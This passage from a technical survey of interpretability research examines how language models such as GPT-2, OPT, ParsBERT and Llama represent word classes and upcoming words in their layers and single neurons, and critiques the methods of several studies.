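In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) also studied the dimensions of a layer's output, but selected them without using a probe's weights. They took ParsBERT, a 12-layer relative of BERT trained only on Persian, and gave it the same 1,000 sentences in eight other languages, from Arabic to Japanese, to see whether Persian's long contact with some of them had left traces in the model. The labels included word class and grammatical case, the form of a noun that marks its role in the sentence. Russian, for example, has an instrumental case for the tool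 used to do something.

The selection method, LAPE, comes from Tang and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to find neurons for single languages. It measures how a unit's activity is distributed over the possible labels. If $p_c$ is the share that falls on label $c$, the unit's score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

which is low when one label dominates. Take an invented unit that is active on 40% of dative nouns and 2% of the nouns in each of three other cases. Its shares are 0.87 and three times 0.043, and its entropy is about 0.77 bits. A unit that is equally active on all four cases would have 2 bits. Basirat and colleagues discarded units that were rarely active, kept those with the lowest entropy and assigned each to the label on which it was most active.

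Few of the case-selective units were in layer 1. Their number rose sharply in layer 2, fell through the middle layers and was highest in layer 12. Word-class units were also common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and more common again in the upper layers. Adjectives and adverbs had the most units, followed by nouns and verbs. Pronouns and adpositions (words such as "in" and "of") had far fewer. This agrees with the older contrast between open and closed classes, and the method used here doesn't depend on a probe's penalties.

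The middle layers have fewer units that specialise in one word class, but they still carry information about word class. The team also trained probes on each layer as a whole, and these recovered nearly the same amount of that information at every depth. A researcher who searches only the middle layers for single units may therefore find few, even where a probe on the whole layer does well.

The result for case is harder to interpret. Most of the case-selective units are selective for the instrumental, which Russian nouns have and Arabic, French and German nouns lack. The counts appear to pool all the languages, so a unit that responds to Russian text in general could be miscounted as an instrumental unit. Two other findings of the study make this more likely. Language-selective units also cluster in layer 2 and the top layers, although most of them respond to Japanese and the Russian ones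 are mainly in the higher layers. And the probes recovered almost nothing about case in Russian or Turkish at any depth, which would be surprising if many units distinguished the instrumental from other cases within those languages. Repeating the selection on Russian sentences alone would show how many of these units respond to case.

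## GPT-2 small: from the grammar of the current word to that of the next

The probes in the studies above were trained to identify the class of the current word, but the same kind of probe can be trained to predict the class of the next word by shifting the labels. Alethea Power did this with GPT-2 small in 2020 in *Looking for Grammar in all the Right Places*, which OpenAI (2020) lists among the final projects of its Scholars program. Power published the result as a blog post rather than a paper, but it is a clear early version of the idea that the first half of a language model processes the text so far and the second half predicts the next word.

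### The sentences

Power started from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which marks each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, and kept the grammatical ones. The program spaCy, which includes a tagger, split each sentence into words and punctuation marks, and GPT-2's own tokenizer split it into tokens. Power kept a sentence only if the two counts were equal, so that each word would line up with one token. This avoids having to choose where to measure a word that spans several tokens, but it removes many sentences with rare words. Equal counts don't guarantee that the pieces match. For "don't", spaCy gives "do" and "n't", while GPT-2's tokenizer gives "don" and "'t".

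Each sentence then received three sets of labels from spaCy. The third set consists of syntactic dependencies, which are the grammatical relations between words. Power's example is "I enjoyed this project!":

| Labels | I | enjoyed | this | project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple part of speech | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Detailed part of speech | personal pronoun | past-tense verb | determiner | singular or mass noun |
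| Syntactic dependency | subject | root | determiner | direct object |

CoLA is small, so Power added sentences from a few months of web pages. A web sentence had to pass the same count test, and its whole sequence of labels had to match that of a grammatical CoLA sentence. The training set for dependencies had 333,427 sentences with 2,643 different patterns, and the one for simple part of speech had 222,794 sentences with 2,837 patterns.

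The filter screens out headlines and fragments without manual labelling, but it also makes the text more regular than ordinary prose. Many CoLA sentences are short examples that linguists invented, and only 157 of the dependency patterns had more than 500 training sentences each. With so few common patterns, the next label is easier to predict than in newspaper text. This affects comparisons between layers less, because every layer receives the same sentences.

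### A classifier for each layer

Power replaced the linear map that produces GPT-2's token scores with one that produces scores for grammatical labels, and trained only this new part, leaving the rest of GPT-2 unchanged. Power repeated this on the output of each of the 12 layers and on the input embedding, which counts as layer 0. If $h_t^{(k)}$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $k$, $y_t$ is the label of that token and $P_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a label, the loss is

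$$ \mathcal{L}_k = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log P_k\big(y_t \mid h_t^{(k)}\big)$$

The lower the loss, the easier it is to read the label from that layer.

For both sets of part-of-speech labels, the loss was lowest at layer 3. For dependencies, it fell until layer 5 and then rose. Power's explanation is that the word alone often determines its part of speech, whereas identifying its dependency also requires its position and neighbours. "Project" is nearly always a noun, but it can be a subject or an object, and a classifier cannot tell which until attention has brought in information from the other words.

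### Moving the labels one word to the left

The rise after layer 5 suggested to Power that the later layers were preparing the output. To test this, Power moved every dependency label one position to the left and trained new classifiers:

$$\mathcal{L}_k^{\text{shift}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t} \log P_k\big(y_{t+1} \mid h_t^{(k)}\big)$$

At "this", the correct answer is now "direct object", the label of "project". The loss was high throughout the first half of the network and fell only in the second half, where it was lowest at layer 8.

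Shifting the labels separates information about the current word's grammar from information about the next word's. GPT-2's attention cannot reach later tokens, so a classifier with shifted labels can rely only on what the words so far make likely. The sentences and vectors are the same for both sets of labels. Layer 8 did better than layer 5 on the shifted labels, so its worse result on the unshifted ones cannot be simply because its vectors are harder to work with.

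Layer 0 also provides a control for the determiner problem in the invented example above, where a neuron seemed to predict nouns mainly because it fired on determiners. The vector at layer 0 contains only the current word and its position, so a classifier trained on it can learn that "this" often comes before an object, but nothing about the rest of the sentence. Classifiers trained on later layers did better, so those layers make information available that the current word does not.

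The shifted loss was much higher than the original one even at its best layer. Power's explanation is that the future "is not precisely known the way the past is". Suppose that after "I enjoyed" the next word is a determiner 50% of the time, a direct object such as "it" 30% of the time and something else 20% of the time. A perfect classifier would give exactly these probabilities, and its average loss would still be

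$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

The label of "enjoyed" itself is almost certain, so the loss on it can approach zero. A higher shifted loss is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 represents the next word's grammar poorly. We can compare the layers at which the two losses are lowest, but not the losses themselves.

The original labels can also depend on words that GPT-2 has not yet received, as with "man" in "The old man the boats".

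### How much the layer numbers mean

Power's classifier for layer 8 can use all 768 numbers in the layer's output, and none of them has to be informative alone, so the experiment doesn't show that layer 8 contains a next-word neuron. The shifted result that Power reports is also for dependencies, not word classes. The best layer for the next word's part of speech may well be different, as it was for the current word.

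Power judged the layers partly by how quickly classifiers trained on them, which is risky. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes linear probes that predict the next token from the layers of two models, one with an extra gate in its attention blocks. The probes did much worse on the deep layers of the model without the gate. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers rescaled each dimension to a standard range, although rescaling doesn't change what a linear probe can express. Some of the rise after layer 5 in GPT-2 could likewise be due to slow training.

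The choice of probe also affects where part of speech appears to be located. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based method located it in higher layers of GPT-2, on average, than a conventional classifier did. A label may also be easy to read in layers that don't compute it. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), linear probes on GPT-2 small distinguished singular from plural early on and equally well in all later layers, but ablating the first feed-forward block did the most damage.

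The order of events is better supported than the exact layers. A year before Power, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) used supertags, detailed word classes that specify what a word combines with on its left and right. The layers of a language model first accumulated information about the left-hand part, then lost it as information about the future formed. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports the same exchange for whole tokens in Llama 2 7B. On 273,000 tokens of new text, linear probes got better from layer to layer at predicting the next token and worse at identifying the current and previous ones. The shift is therefore not limited to GPT-2 or to Power's filtered sentences.

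Power also looked for the attention heads that the labels depend on. Each attention block has several heads, which collect information separately. Power first ranked the heads using gradients, much as attribution scores do, but the ranking poorly predicted the effect of removing a head. Power then removed heads one at a time and found that many labels depended on very few of them. This ablation measured the effect on the grammar classifier's loss, not on GPT-2's own predictions.

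### Early neurons that recognise single words

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied neurons in the strict sense in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either at zero or active, and no threshold is needed to tell which.

In the first half of the network, many neurons never fired in a varied text sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were silent. The second half had no comparable share of silent neurons. Many of the early neurons that did fire were token detectors. A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, fired on at least 95% of their occurrences (recall), and had at least 95% of its firings on those tokens (precision). The largest model had 5,351 token detectors.

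Most detectors covered variants of one word. One detector, in layer 10 of 64, fired on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Another in the same layer fired on "he", "him" and "himself", in several spellings. Someone who read only its windows might call it a pronoun neuron, although it does not fire on "she" or "they". Early layers are therefore likely to contain neurons that look like word-class detectors but respond to a narrower set of words.

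The output weights of these neurons also fit Power's picture. A "weather" neuron in layer 5 raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowered that of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors lowered the scores of their own triggers in this way. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the removal of information about the current word, which would help explain why that information becomes harder to read in later layers. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that words rarely occur twice in a row, so "weather" is unlikely to follow "weather". Even if these neurons do remove a word's identity, the vector may keep its class, such as the information that "weather" is a noun.

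The counts of silent neurons don't carry over directly to GPT-2, whose activation function rarely gives an exact zero.

### The word after the next

If the middle layers represent upcoming words, they may represent more than the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined this in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". Pal, Sun and colleagues tested whether the vector at "in" already contains information about "York".

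The team copied the vector at "in" from a given layer and inserted it into the same layer of a separate run, at the end of a short prompt optimised to bring out such information. They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model continued with "York". Accuracy peaked at about 48% when the vector came from layer 14 of 28. For the immediate next token, it peaked at the last layer.

Supplying "New" reveals part of the answer, so the figure needs a baseline. A table of which token most often follows each token was right 20.1% of the time. Linear models given only the layer-14 vector, without "New", were right about a quarter of the time for most kinds of token. The test also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Pal and colleagues found that accuracy was 26% where the model's confidence in that token was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%.

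In a window study, a neuron in the middle layers may therefore respond to something beyond the next word. A neuron that fires when a noun is due within the next two words would fire before "dog" in "the dog" and also before "old" in "the old dog". It would look imprecise if the study counted only the class of the next word. Counting the class of the word after that as well takes little extra work.

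### Function words early, content words late

Researchers can also track the predicted word itself through the layers. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an earlier layer's vector, as if the model ended there. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) uses it to show that in GPT-2 the correct next token appears roughly in the middle layers and becomes more probable in later ones. But where the token first appears depends on the lens. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a lens that learns a separate map for each layer ranks the final token first about 20% of the time as early as layer 1, where the logit lens finds almost nothing. Some information about the next word is therefore present from the start, though common word pairs may account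 for much of it. Pal and colleagues' table of word pairs was right about as often, though on a different test.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used such a learned lens to compare word classes. The tuned lens adjusts the vector $h^{(k)}$ before the final conversion,

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h^{(k)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_k h^{(k)} + b_k)$$

where training sets $A_k$ and $b_k$ so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The team gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia that stopped at random points, 100,000 for each model and word class. They tagged the word that the model predicted and noted the first layer at which the lens ranked it first.

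In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, a predicted determiner first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives got there close to layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the model's final prediction for function words and punctuation as for content words.

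Early layers may predict determiners correctly just because determiners are frequent. At layer 1 of Pythia, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. A layer that ranked "the" first at every position would get every final "the" right without representing where determiners belong. Almost 80% of the tokens ranked first at layer 1 were no longer first at the last layer, so an early "the" is weak evidence that the model will produce it. Gupta and colleagues therefore call the early predictions statistical guesses. They also checked that these guesses do not simply come from the training of the lens. When they reduced the weight of "the" in that training by a factor of 1,000, it was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers.

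The lens tracks one particular word, so the late layer for content words doesn't show when the model represents the word's class. After "She poured the", a model could represent "noun" well before it predicts "coffee". Adding up the lens's probabilities for all nouns at each layer would show whether the class comes first. Layer 20 of 32 and Power's layer 8 of 12 are both about two thirds of the way up, but the match may be a coincidence, because Power measured a grammatical label and Gupta and colleagues measured a specific word.

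### Predicting a word and classifying one

Does GPT-2 predict the next word by a process that resembles working out parts of speech? Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two processes without first having to describe either. They make a variant of each model by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether the first model's vectors are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model, and repeat the check with the roles swapped. "Close" means that a linear map can turn one set of vectors into the other. If $s$ is the number of times the model's own variant was at least as close over $n$ rounds of two checks each, the score is

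$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two processes are indistinguishable, each check is equally likely to go either way, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Both "models" compared here were GPT-2, on two different tasks. One was ordinary prediction on 100 sentences of web text. In the other, the prompt paired words with their classes, such as "tree" with "noun" and "run" with "verb", and GPT-2 had to supply "adjective" for "fluffy". The congruity between the two tasks was 0.48 over all tokens. When the deviation was in the expected direction, a model's own variant was closer in 76% of the checks. Sun and Toneva also built small networks to solve a puzzle by known methods. Among these, different methods based on sorting had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, while sorting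 and counting had a congruity of 0.01. By that standard, GPT-2 seems to use related but different processes for its two tasks.

They then split the positions by the token that came next:

| Next token | Congruity with the classification task |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.48 |
| Articles | not distinguishable from all tokens |
| Prepositions | not distinguishable from all tokens |
| Sentence-ending punctuation | higher, medium effect |
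| Closing brackets and quotation marks | higher, medium effect |
| Punctuation in general | higher, small effect |
| Opening brackets and quotation marks | higher, small effect |

Sun and Toneva had expected this pattern because, in their view, the choice of an article or a preposition depends heavily on meaning, while ending a sentence requires the model to identify its subject, verb and object. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also had no groups for nouns, verbs or adjectives, which matter most for next-word neurons. The classification task concerns a word already in the prompt, so even a high score would show only that prediction resembles labelling current words, not that GPT-2 represents the class of the next word.

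### Why researchers search the middle layers

These results make the middle layers, 4 to 9 in GPT-2 small, a reasonable place to look for next-word neurons. Many neurons in earlier layers respond to single words, and the exact next token is easiest to read from the last layers. The best layer for the current word's dependency (5) and the best for the next word's (8) are both in this range. Layer 3, the best for the current word's part of speech, is just outside it, so a search limited to the middle layers could miss good current-word neurons.

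Units for single word classes may also be rare in the middle layers, as they were in ParsBERT, so it is safer to apply Power's shift to every neuron in every layer. This means scoring each neuron's firings against the class of the current word and then against the class of the next. A next-word neuron should score better on the class of the next word, even among windows that end in the same word.

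## GPT-2 Large: the neuron that predicts " an"

The clearest early example of a neuron tied to an upcoming word concerns a single target token. In 2023, at a 48-hour hackathon, Miller and Neo tried to find out how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 774 million parameters, they found one neuron that does much to produce the token " an". (The space is part of the token. GPT-2 has a separate token for "an" without it.)

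The neuron fires on the word before "an". The summary of the hackathon entry was unclear about this. Neel Nanda commented that "encoding for an" sounds like a neuron that activates on "an", whereas this one predicts it.

This neuron predicts "an" rather than "a". Both words are determiners, so it is not a word-class neuron. The experiment was still better controlled than most searches for word-class neurons, and later work on next-word neurons builds on it.

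### Two prompts that differ in one fruit

English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so it must produce the article before the word that determines its form. Miller and Neo found it surprisingly hard to find a prompt after which " an" was the most probable token. They gave up on GPT-2 small and moved to GPT-2 Large.

GPT-2 Large gives " an" a probability of 64% after the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". Without the first sentence, the model tends toward other continuations, such as "picked up". When "lemon" replaces "apple" in the full prompt, the top prediction becomes " a".

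Both windows end in "picked" and have the same length and structure, so a neuron that responds only to "picked" will have about the same activation in both. This removes the confound in the example of the invented noun neuron.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a part of the model contributes to the difference between its predictions on two such prompts. Miller and Neo first ran the apple prompt and saved the activations of every layer. Then they ran the lemon prompt, but replaced one layer's activations with those saved from the apple prompt. If the prediction moves toward " an", that layer carries information that affects the choice between " a" and " an".

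Let $D$ be the model's score for " an" minus its score for " a", before the scores become probabilities. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the patch restores the whole difference, and 0 means it changes nothing. A negative value means the patch pushes the model further toward " a".

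The feed-forward blocks in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Miller and Neo count from 0, so layer 31 is the 32nd of 36. The block in layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so its effect was unsurprising. Patching the block in layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Patching the attention blocks suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" around layer 26.

Miller and Neo then patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. This works because neurons in the same layer do not affect one another's activations. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, slightly more than the whole block. The other 5,119 neurons therefore add almost nothing in total, although some may cancel each other out.

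The other half of the difference remains unexplained. Miller and Neo mention that the block in layer 33 may raise the score of " a" in the lemon run, which a patch in layer 31 would not necessarily prevent. The result also comes from one pair of prompts. It shows that restoring this neuron is enough to recover half of the difference, but not that the model needs the neuron, which ablation would test.

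The logit lens shows the scores moving toward " a" over the first 30 layers, then sharply toward " an" after the feed-forward block of layer 31. Miller and Neo suspect that the earlier layers determine that an indefinite article comes next, and that " a" leads there because it is more common. If so, the model represents the next word's class well before its form. Patching with these prompts can't detect that step, because an article comes next in both and any neuron that signals an upcoming article would be equally active for each. Finding such a neuron would take two prompts whose next words belong to different classes.

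### The neuron on ordinary text

To see whether the neuron behaves this way elsewhere, Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens of varied text. They grouped the positions by the neuron's activation, in steps of 0.2, and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each group. The share rose with the activation, and " an" was almost always the top prediction above an activation of about 10.

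This measures precision using the model's own prediction as the label, which is partly circular. The neuron raises the score of " an", so a very strong activation will more or less automatically make " an" the top prediction. The actual next word would be a more independent label, and it would also show whether the neuron fires where the model gets the article wrong. The text contained " an" about 12,000 times, but GPT-2 Large ranked it first only about 1,500 times, so it ranked some other token first for at least 10,500 of the occurrences. If the neuron fired at many of those, its activation would have correctly indicated " an" even though the model's top prediction was something else.

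### Congruence

The neuron's weights explain its effect. Miller and Neo define the congruence of neuron $i$ with token $t$ as the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token:

$$c_{i,t} = w_{\text{out},i} \cdot e_t$$

GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read input tokens and to score possible next tokens. If we ignore the normalisation before the final scores, $c_{i,t}$ is therefore how much one unit of the neuron's activation adds directly to the score of $t$. For example, if the congruence is 0.5 and the activation is 6, the neuron adds 3 to the score.

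Neuron 892 has a far higher congruence with " an" than with random tokens such as " had", and no other neuron has a higher congruence with " an". Its other strong matches include "An", " An", "an" and " Ancients", which are similar in form rather than meaning. A commenter asked why the two researchers had not used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. The researchers replied that length matters here because a neuron with longer output weights changes the scores more. But congruence doesn't include how strongly a neuron activates in practice, so the neuron with the highest congruence doesn't necessarily contribute the most.

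Miller and Neo used congruence to search for similar neurons, since it can be calculated from the weights alone. For each token, they found the most congruent neuron and checked how far it was ahead of the runner-up. For " though", the most congruent was neuron 1921 of layer 28. Its activation was a much poorer guide to when the model predicts " though" than neuron 892's was for " an", because neuron 1921 also predicts " however", and every position where it fired and " however" was the top prediction had counted as an error.

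The neuron seemed imprecise more because its label was narrow than because of how it behaved. It would look more precise if both " though" and " however" counted as correct, and other words of the same kind might belong in the group too. Grouping these words is a small step from a single token toward a word class. However, the two words are similar in meaning as well as in grammar, so the neuron could represent contrast rather than a type of adverb. One could test this with adverbs that do not express contrast, such as "therefore".

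Miller and Neo then looked for cleaner pairs, in which the neuron and the token are each other's best match. The top pair was neuron 4142 of layer 33 and the token "i", and in all five of the best pairs the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. This search favours neurons for single tokens by design. A neuron that raised the scores of all nouns equally would have no standout match, so the search would miss it.

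### What a search of the middle layers would miss

The middle layers of GPT-2 Large are layers 9 to 26, counting from 0. A search of only these layers would miss both the " an" neuron in layer 31 and the " though" neuron in layer 28.

The middle layers may still affect the choice. Miller and Neo also compared the vector at "picked" with the input weights of neuron 892, layer by layer. The two began to align at about layer 16, and no single layer was mainly responsible. The signal that activates the neuron therefore seems to build up over many layers.

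Congruence would not reveal the neurons that contribute to this build-up, because it measures only a neuron's direct effect on the token scores. A neuron in layer 18 can help to produce " an" by activating neuron 892 and still have no congruence with " an". Finding such neurons in the middle layers requires the windows or an intervention, not just the output weights.

### The attention heads that activate next-token neurons

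Neo continued this work with Cohen and Barez in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (EMNLP 2024). They call a neuron a next-token neuron if its output weights closely match the embedding of one token, and they score each neuron by its highest congruence with any token in the vocabulary. For most tokens, the most congruent neuron in GPT-2 Large was in the later layers, so they took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers.

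To find which attention heads make these neurons fire, they took the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated each neuron most. They then cut text from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. One news article about a baseball team shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and", after which the neuron for "go" fires. This step is useful in any window study because it shows how much of the window the neuron depends on.

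A head's contribution to a neuron is the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. Neo and colleagues call a head active on a prompt if its contribution is more than two standard deviations above the average. Some heads were active on only some of a neuron's prompts, and those prompts often had something in common. One head activated the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For the "number" neuron, one head was active on rankings ("peaked at number one") and another on identification numbers ("passport number").

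The windows of a next-token neuron may have little in common apart from the word that follows. Someone who read only windows about rankings would give the "number" neuron too narrow a label. A next-word neuron for nouns could be labeled too narrowly in the same way, since different heads might activate it after a determiner, an adjective and a preposition.

The evidence for the explanations as a whole is modest. GPT-4 wrote a description of each head from its active and inactive prompts, then used the description to classify ten new prompts. The score is the average of two shares: the share of its "active" answers that were right and the share of its "inactive" answers that were right. Guessing would give about 0.5, and the mean for GPT-2 Large was 0.575. The mean was low partly because GPT-4 failed to recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases.

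Neo and colleagues also ablated the heads. In all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on the others. The difference was statistically clear, but the drop was small compared with the original probability. Other heads may have the same effect. Llama's neurons show similar redundancy. The study covers only the strongest activations, so it does not show what these neurons do when their token is merely possible.

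### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

One neuron in one model could be an accident of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested for this with five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. The copies of each size had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights.

For each neuron in one copy, the team correlated its activations with those of every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens. They took the highest correlation in each copy and averaged the four values. With so many candidates, some neurons will match well by chance, so they repeated the calculation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer and subtracted this result from the original average. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons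 (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with about 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

Gurnee and colleagues then labelled the text with several hundred properties, including spaCy's tags for part of speech, syntactic dependency and word form. They measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation $v$ each yes-or-no label $y$ explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

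Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens that have the property. Suppose that 10% of tokens are plurals, and that a neuron's variance is 1.0 overall, 0.2 among non-plurals and 0.5 among plurals. The label then explains $1 - (0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5) = 0.77$ of the variance, so "plural" would be a good description.

Many universal neurons were syntax neurons, which respond to features of the current word, such as negation, plurals or verb forms. They were not concentrated in any part of the network. The team also shifted its single-word labels by one position, so that each token carried the label of the token before it. This revealed many neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6 of 24. A study window that covers only the current and next word would give no good label for these neurons. Shifting the syntactic labels in the opposite direction, as Power did for whole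 layers, would test for next-word neurons instead.

For the effects of neurons on the output, the team applied the labels to the token scores that each neuron raises or lowers, and looked for tokens that moved together:

| Type | Effect on token scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | raises a related set, leaves most others alone | numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
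| Suppression neuron | lowers a related set, leaves most others alone | tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition neuron | raises one part of the vocabulary, lowers the rest | tokens with and without a space in front |

Other sets included second-person pronouns and single-digit numbers. These are larger than the " though" and " however" pair, and second-person pronouns belong to one word class, but both sets are far narrower than "noun" or "verb".

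Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of GPT-2 medium until close to the end, where suppression neurons predominated. All five copies of the model had this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters largely had it too. The second half of the middle layers is therefore a reasonable place to look for neurons that favour a set of next tokens, although the best examples will often be in later layers.

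Suppression neurons make windows harder to interpret because they fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years is active before years, so a window count would give it a high lift and the label "a year comes next", even though it makes years less probable. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons with opposite effects together produce a better-calibrated estimate. A supposed noun neuron may also suppress nouns, in which case ablating it would make nouns more probable.

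Gurnee and colleagues concluded from the small share of universal neurons that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. The comparison alone can't establish this, because two models could both rely on single neurons but split functions among them differently.

### How newer models choose between "a" and "an"

Identifying neuron 892 does not explain how GPT-2 takes account of the sound of a noun it has not yet written. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this question in three newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using directions rather than neurons.

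The first experiment tested whether the token embeddings contain information about sound. A linear classifier learned to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an", using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple". On exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where the first letter suggests the wrong article, it got 41 of 41 right in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. After the classifier's direction was removed from the embeddings, a second classifier did no better than chance, so the information lies along a single direction.

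To find out whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee created 500 artificial tokens with embeddings that resembled those of real words, but set each token's value along the sound direction themselves. They put each token into a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate it into English, starting from "I saw". The models favoured "a" when the value was typical of consonants and "an", though less strongly, when it was typical of vowels. No model had seen these tokens in training, so memorised pairs of article and noun cannot explain the result.

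In ordinary text, the model has to anticipate the noun because it isn't already in the prompt, as it is in a translation. To test this, Kim and Lee adapted the Future Lens method. They trained a linear map from the vector at the word before the article to the model's final vector at the article, where the model predicts the noun. In late layers, the actual following word was among the map's top five candidates about 90% of the time, well above the rate at randomly chosen positions. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the rate was 81.8%, compared with 45.1% at random positions. The test used only positions where the model had predicted both words correctly, so these figures describe favourable cases.

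Finally, Kim and Lee traced the sound direction back through the map to the word before the article and changed the vector's value along that direction. This flipped the article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers of the three smaller models, and in 86.1% of cases at layer 78 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the models predict the noun and use its sound to choose the article.

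The forecast is well supported, because knowing that "an" comes next is not enough to identify the noun, but the evidence that the forecast determines the article is weaker. In the training examples, "an" always goes with a vowel sound, so the map may have learned to turn "an comes next" into "a vowel sound follows". The direction traced back through the map would then partly be the direction for "an", and changing it would flip the article without involving any noun. The flips occur only in the last layers, which would also fit this explanation. Repeating the test after removing the part of the direction that overlaps with the difference between "an" and "a" would help to separate the two explanations. Kim and Lee note that they have not identified the exact computations.

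For window studies, what the neuron anticipates matters more than how it works, because a neuron that fires before an article could be tracking the noun after it. The Future Lens results had already suggested this for the middle layers of GPT-J.

### A claim about the last layer of GPT-2 small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a preprint from April, raises the possibility that readable neurons occur only at the end of the network. Balogh examined all 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small (layer 11, counting from 0) on 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia, and assigned roles to 27 of them. Five "core" neurons fire together on about 11% of tokens and push the prediction toward common tokens such as "the", "in" and "and". Ten others mainly suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks. The remaining seven fire on most text, and the layer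 improves the prediction most where few of these seven are active.

Ablating the first 20 of these neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.1%. The five core neurons accounted for only 0.2%, although they produce more than half of the layer's output on the tokens where they fire together. The size of a neuron's output is therefore a poor guide to how much the prediction depends on it.

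Balogh then surveyed all 12 layers automatically and found no comparable structure in the earlier ones. The main measure was the overlap between two neurons, which is the number of positions where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. The highest overlap in any earlier layer was 0.384, compared with 0.998 among the core neurons of layer 11. But the survey's maximum for layer 11 was only 0.123, so it missed the structure that Balogh had already identified there by other means. Its failure to find one in layers 0 to 10 is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

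High firing rates alone could also produce the overlap of 0.998. The core neurons fire on 90% to 100% of the tokens in question, and two unrelated neurons that each fired on 99.9% of them would overlap by 0.998. High firing rates similarly limit the lift of the seven neurons that fire on most text. One of them, labelled "clausal continuation", fires on 88.4% of all tokens, so its lift for any word class cannot exceed 1.13.

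The survey looked for groups of neurons that fire together, not for neurons that anticipate a word class, so even if it is sound, it is not evidence against next-word neurons in the middle layers. Balogh studied one model on one type of text, and has not tested the prediction that deeper models have the same structure in their last layer. The preprint's tuned-lens measurements suggest that much of the computation for predicting the next token happens before the last layer. The share of tokens that the lens predicts correctly rises by more than five percentage points per layer in layers 7 to 9, but by only 1.7 points in layer 11. Balogh's layer 7 is Power's layer 8, where the grammar of the next word was easiest to read.

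## Llama 3 8B: neurons tied to the class of the next word

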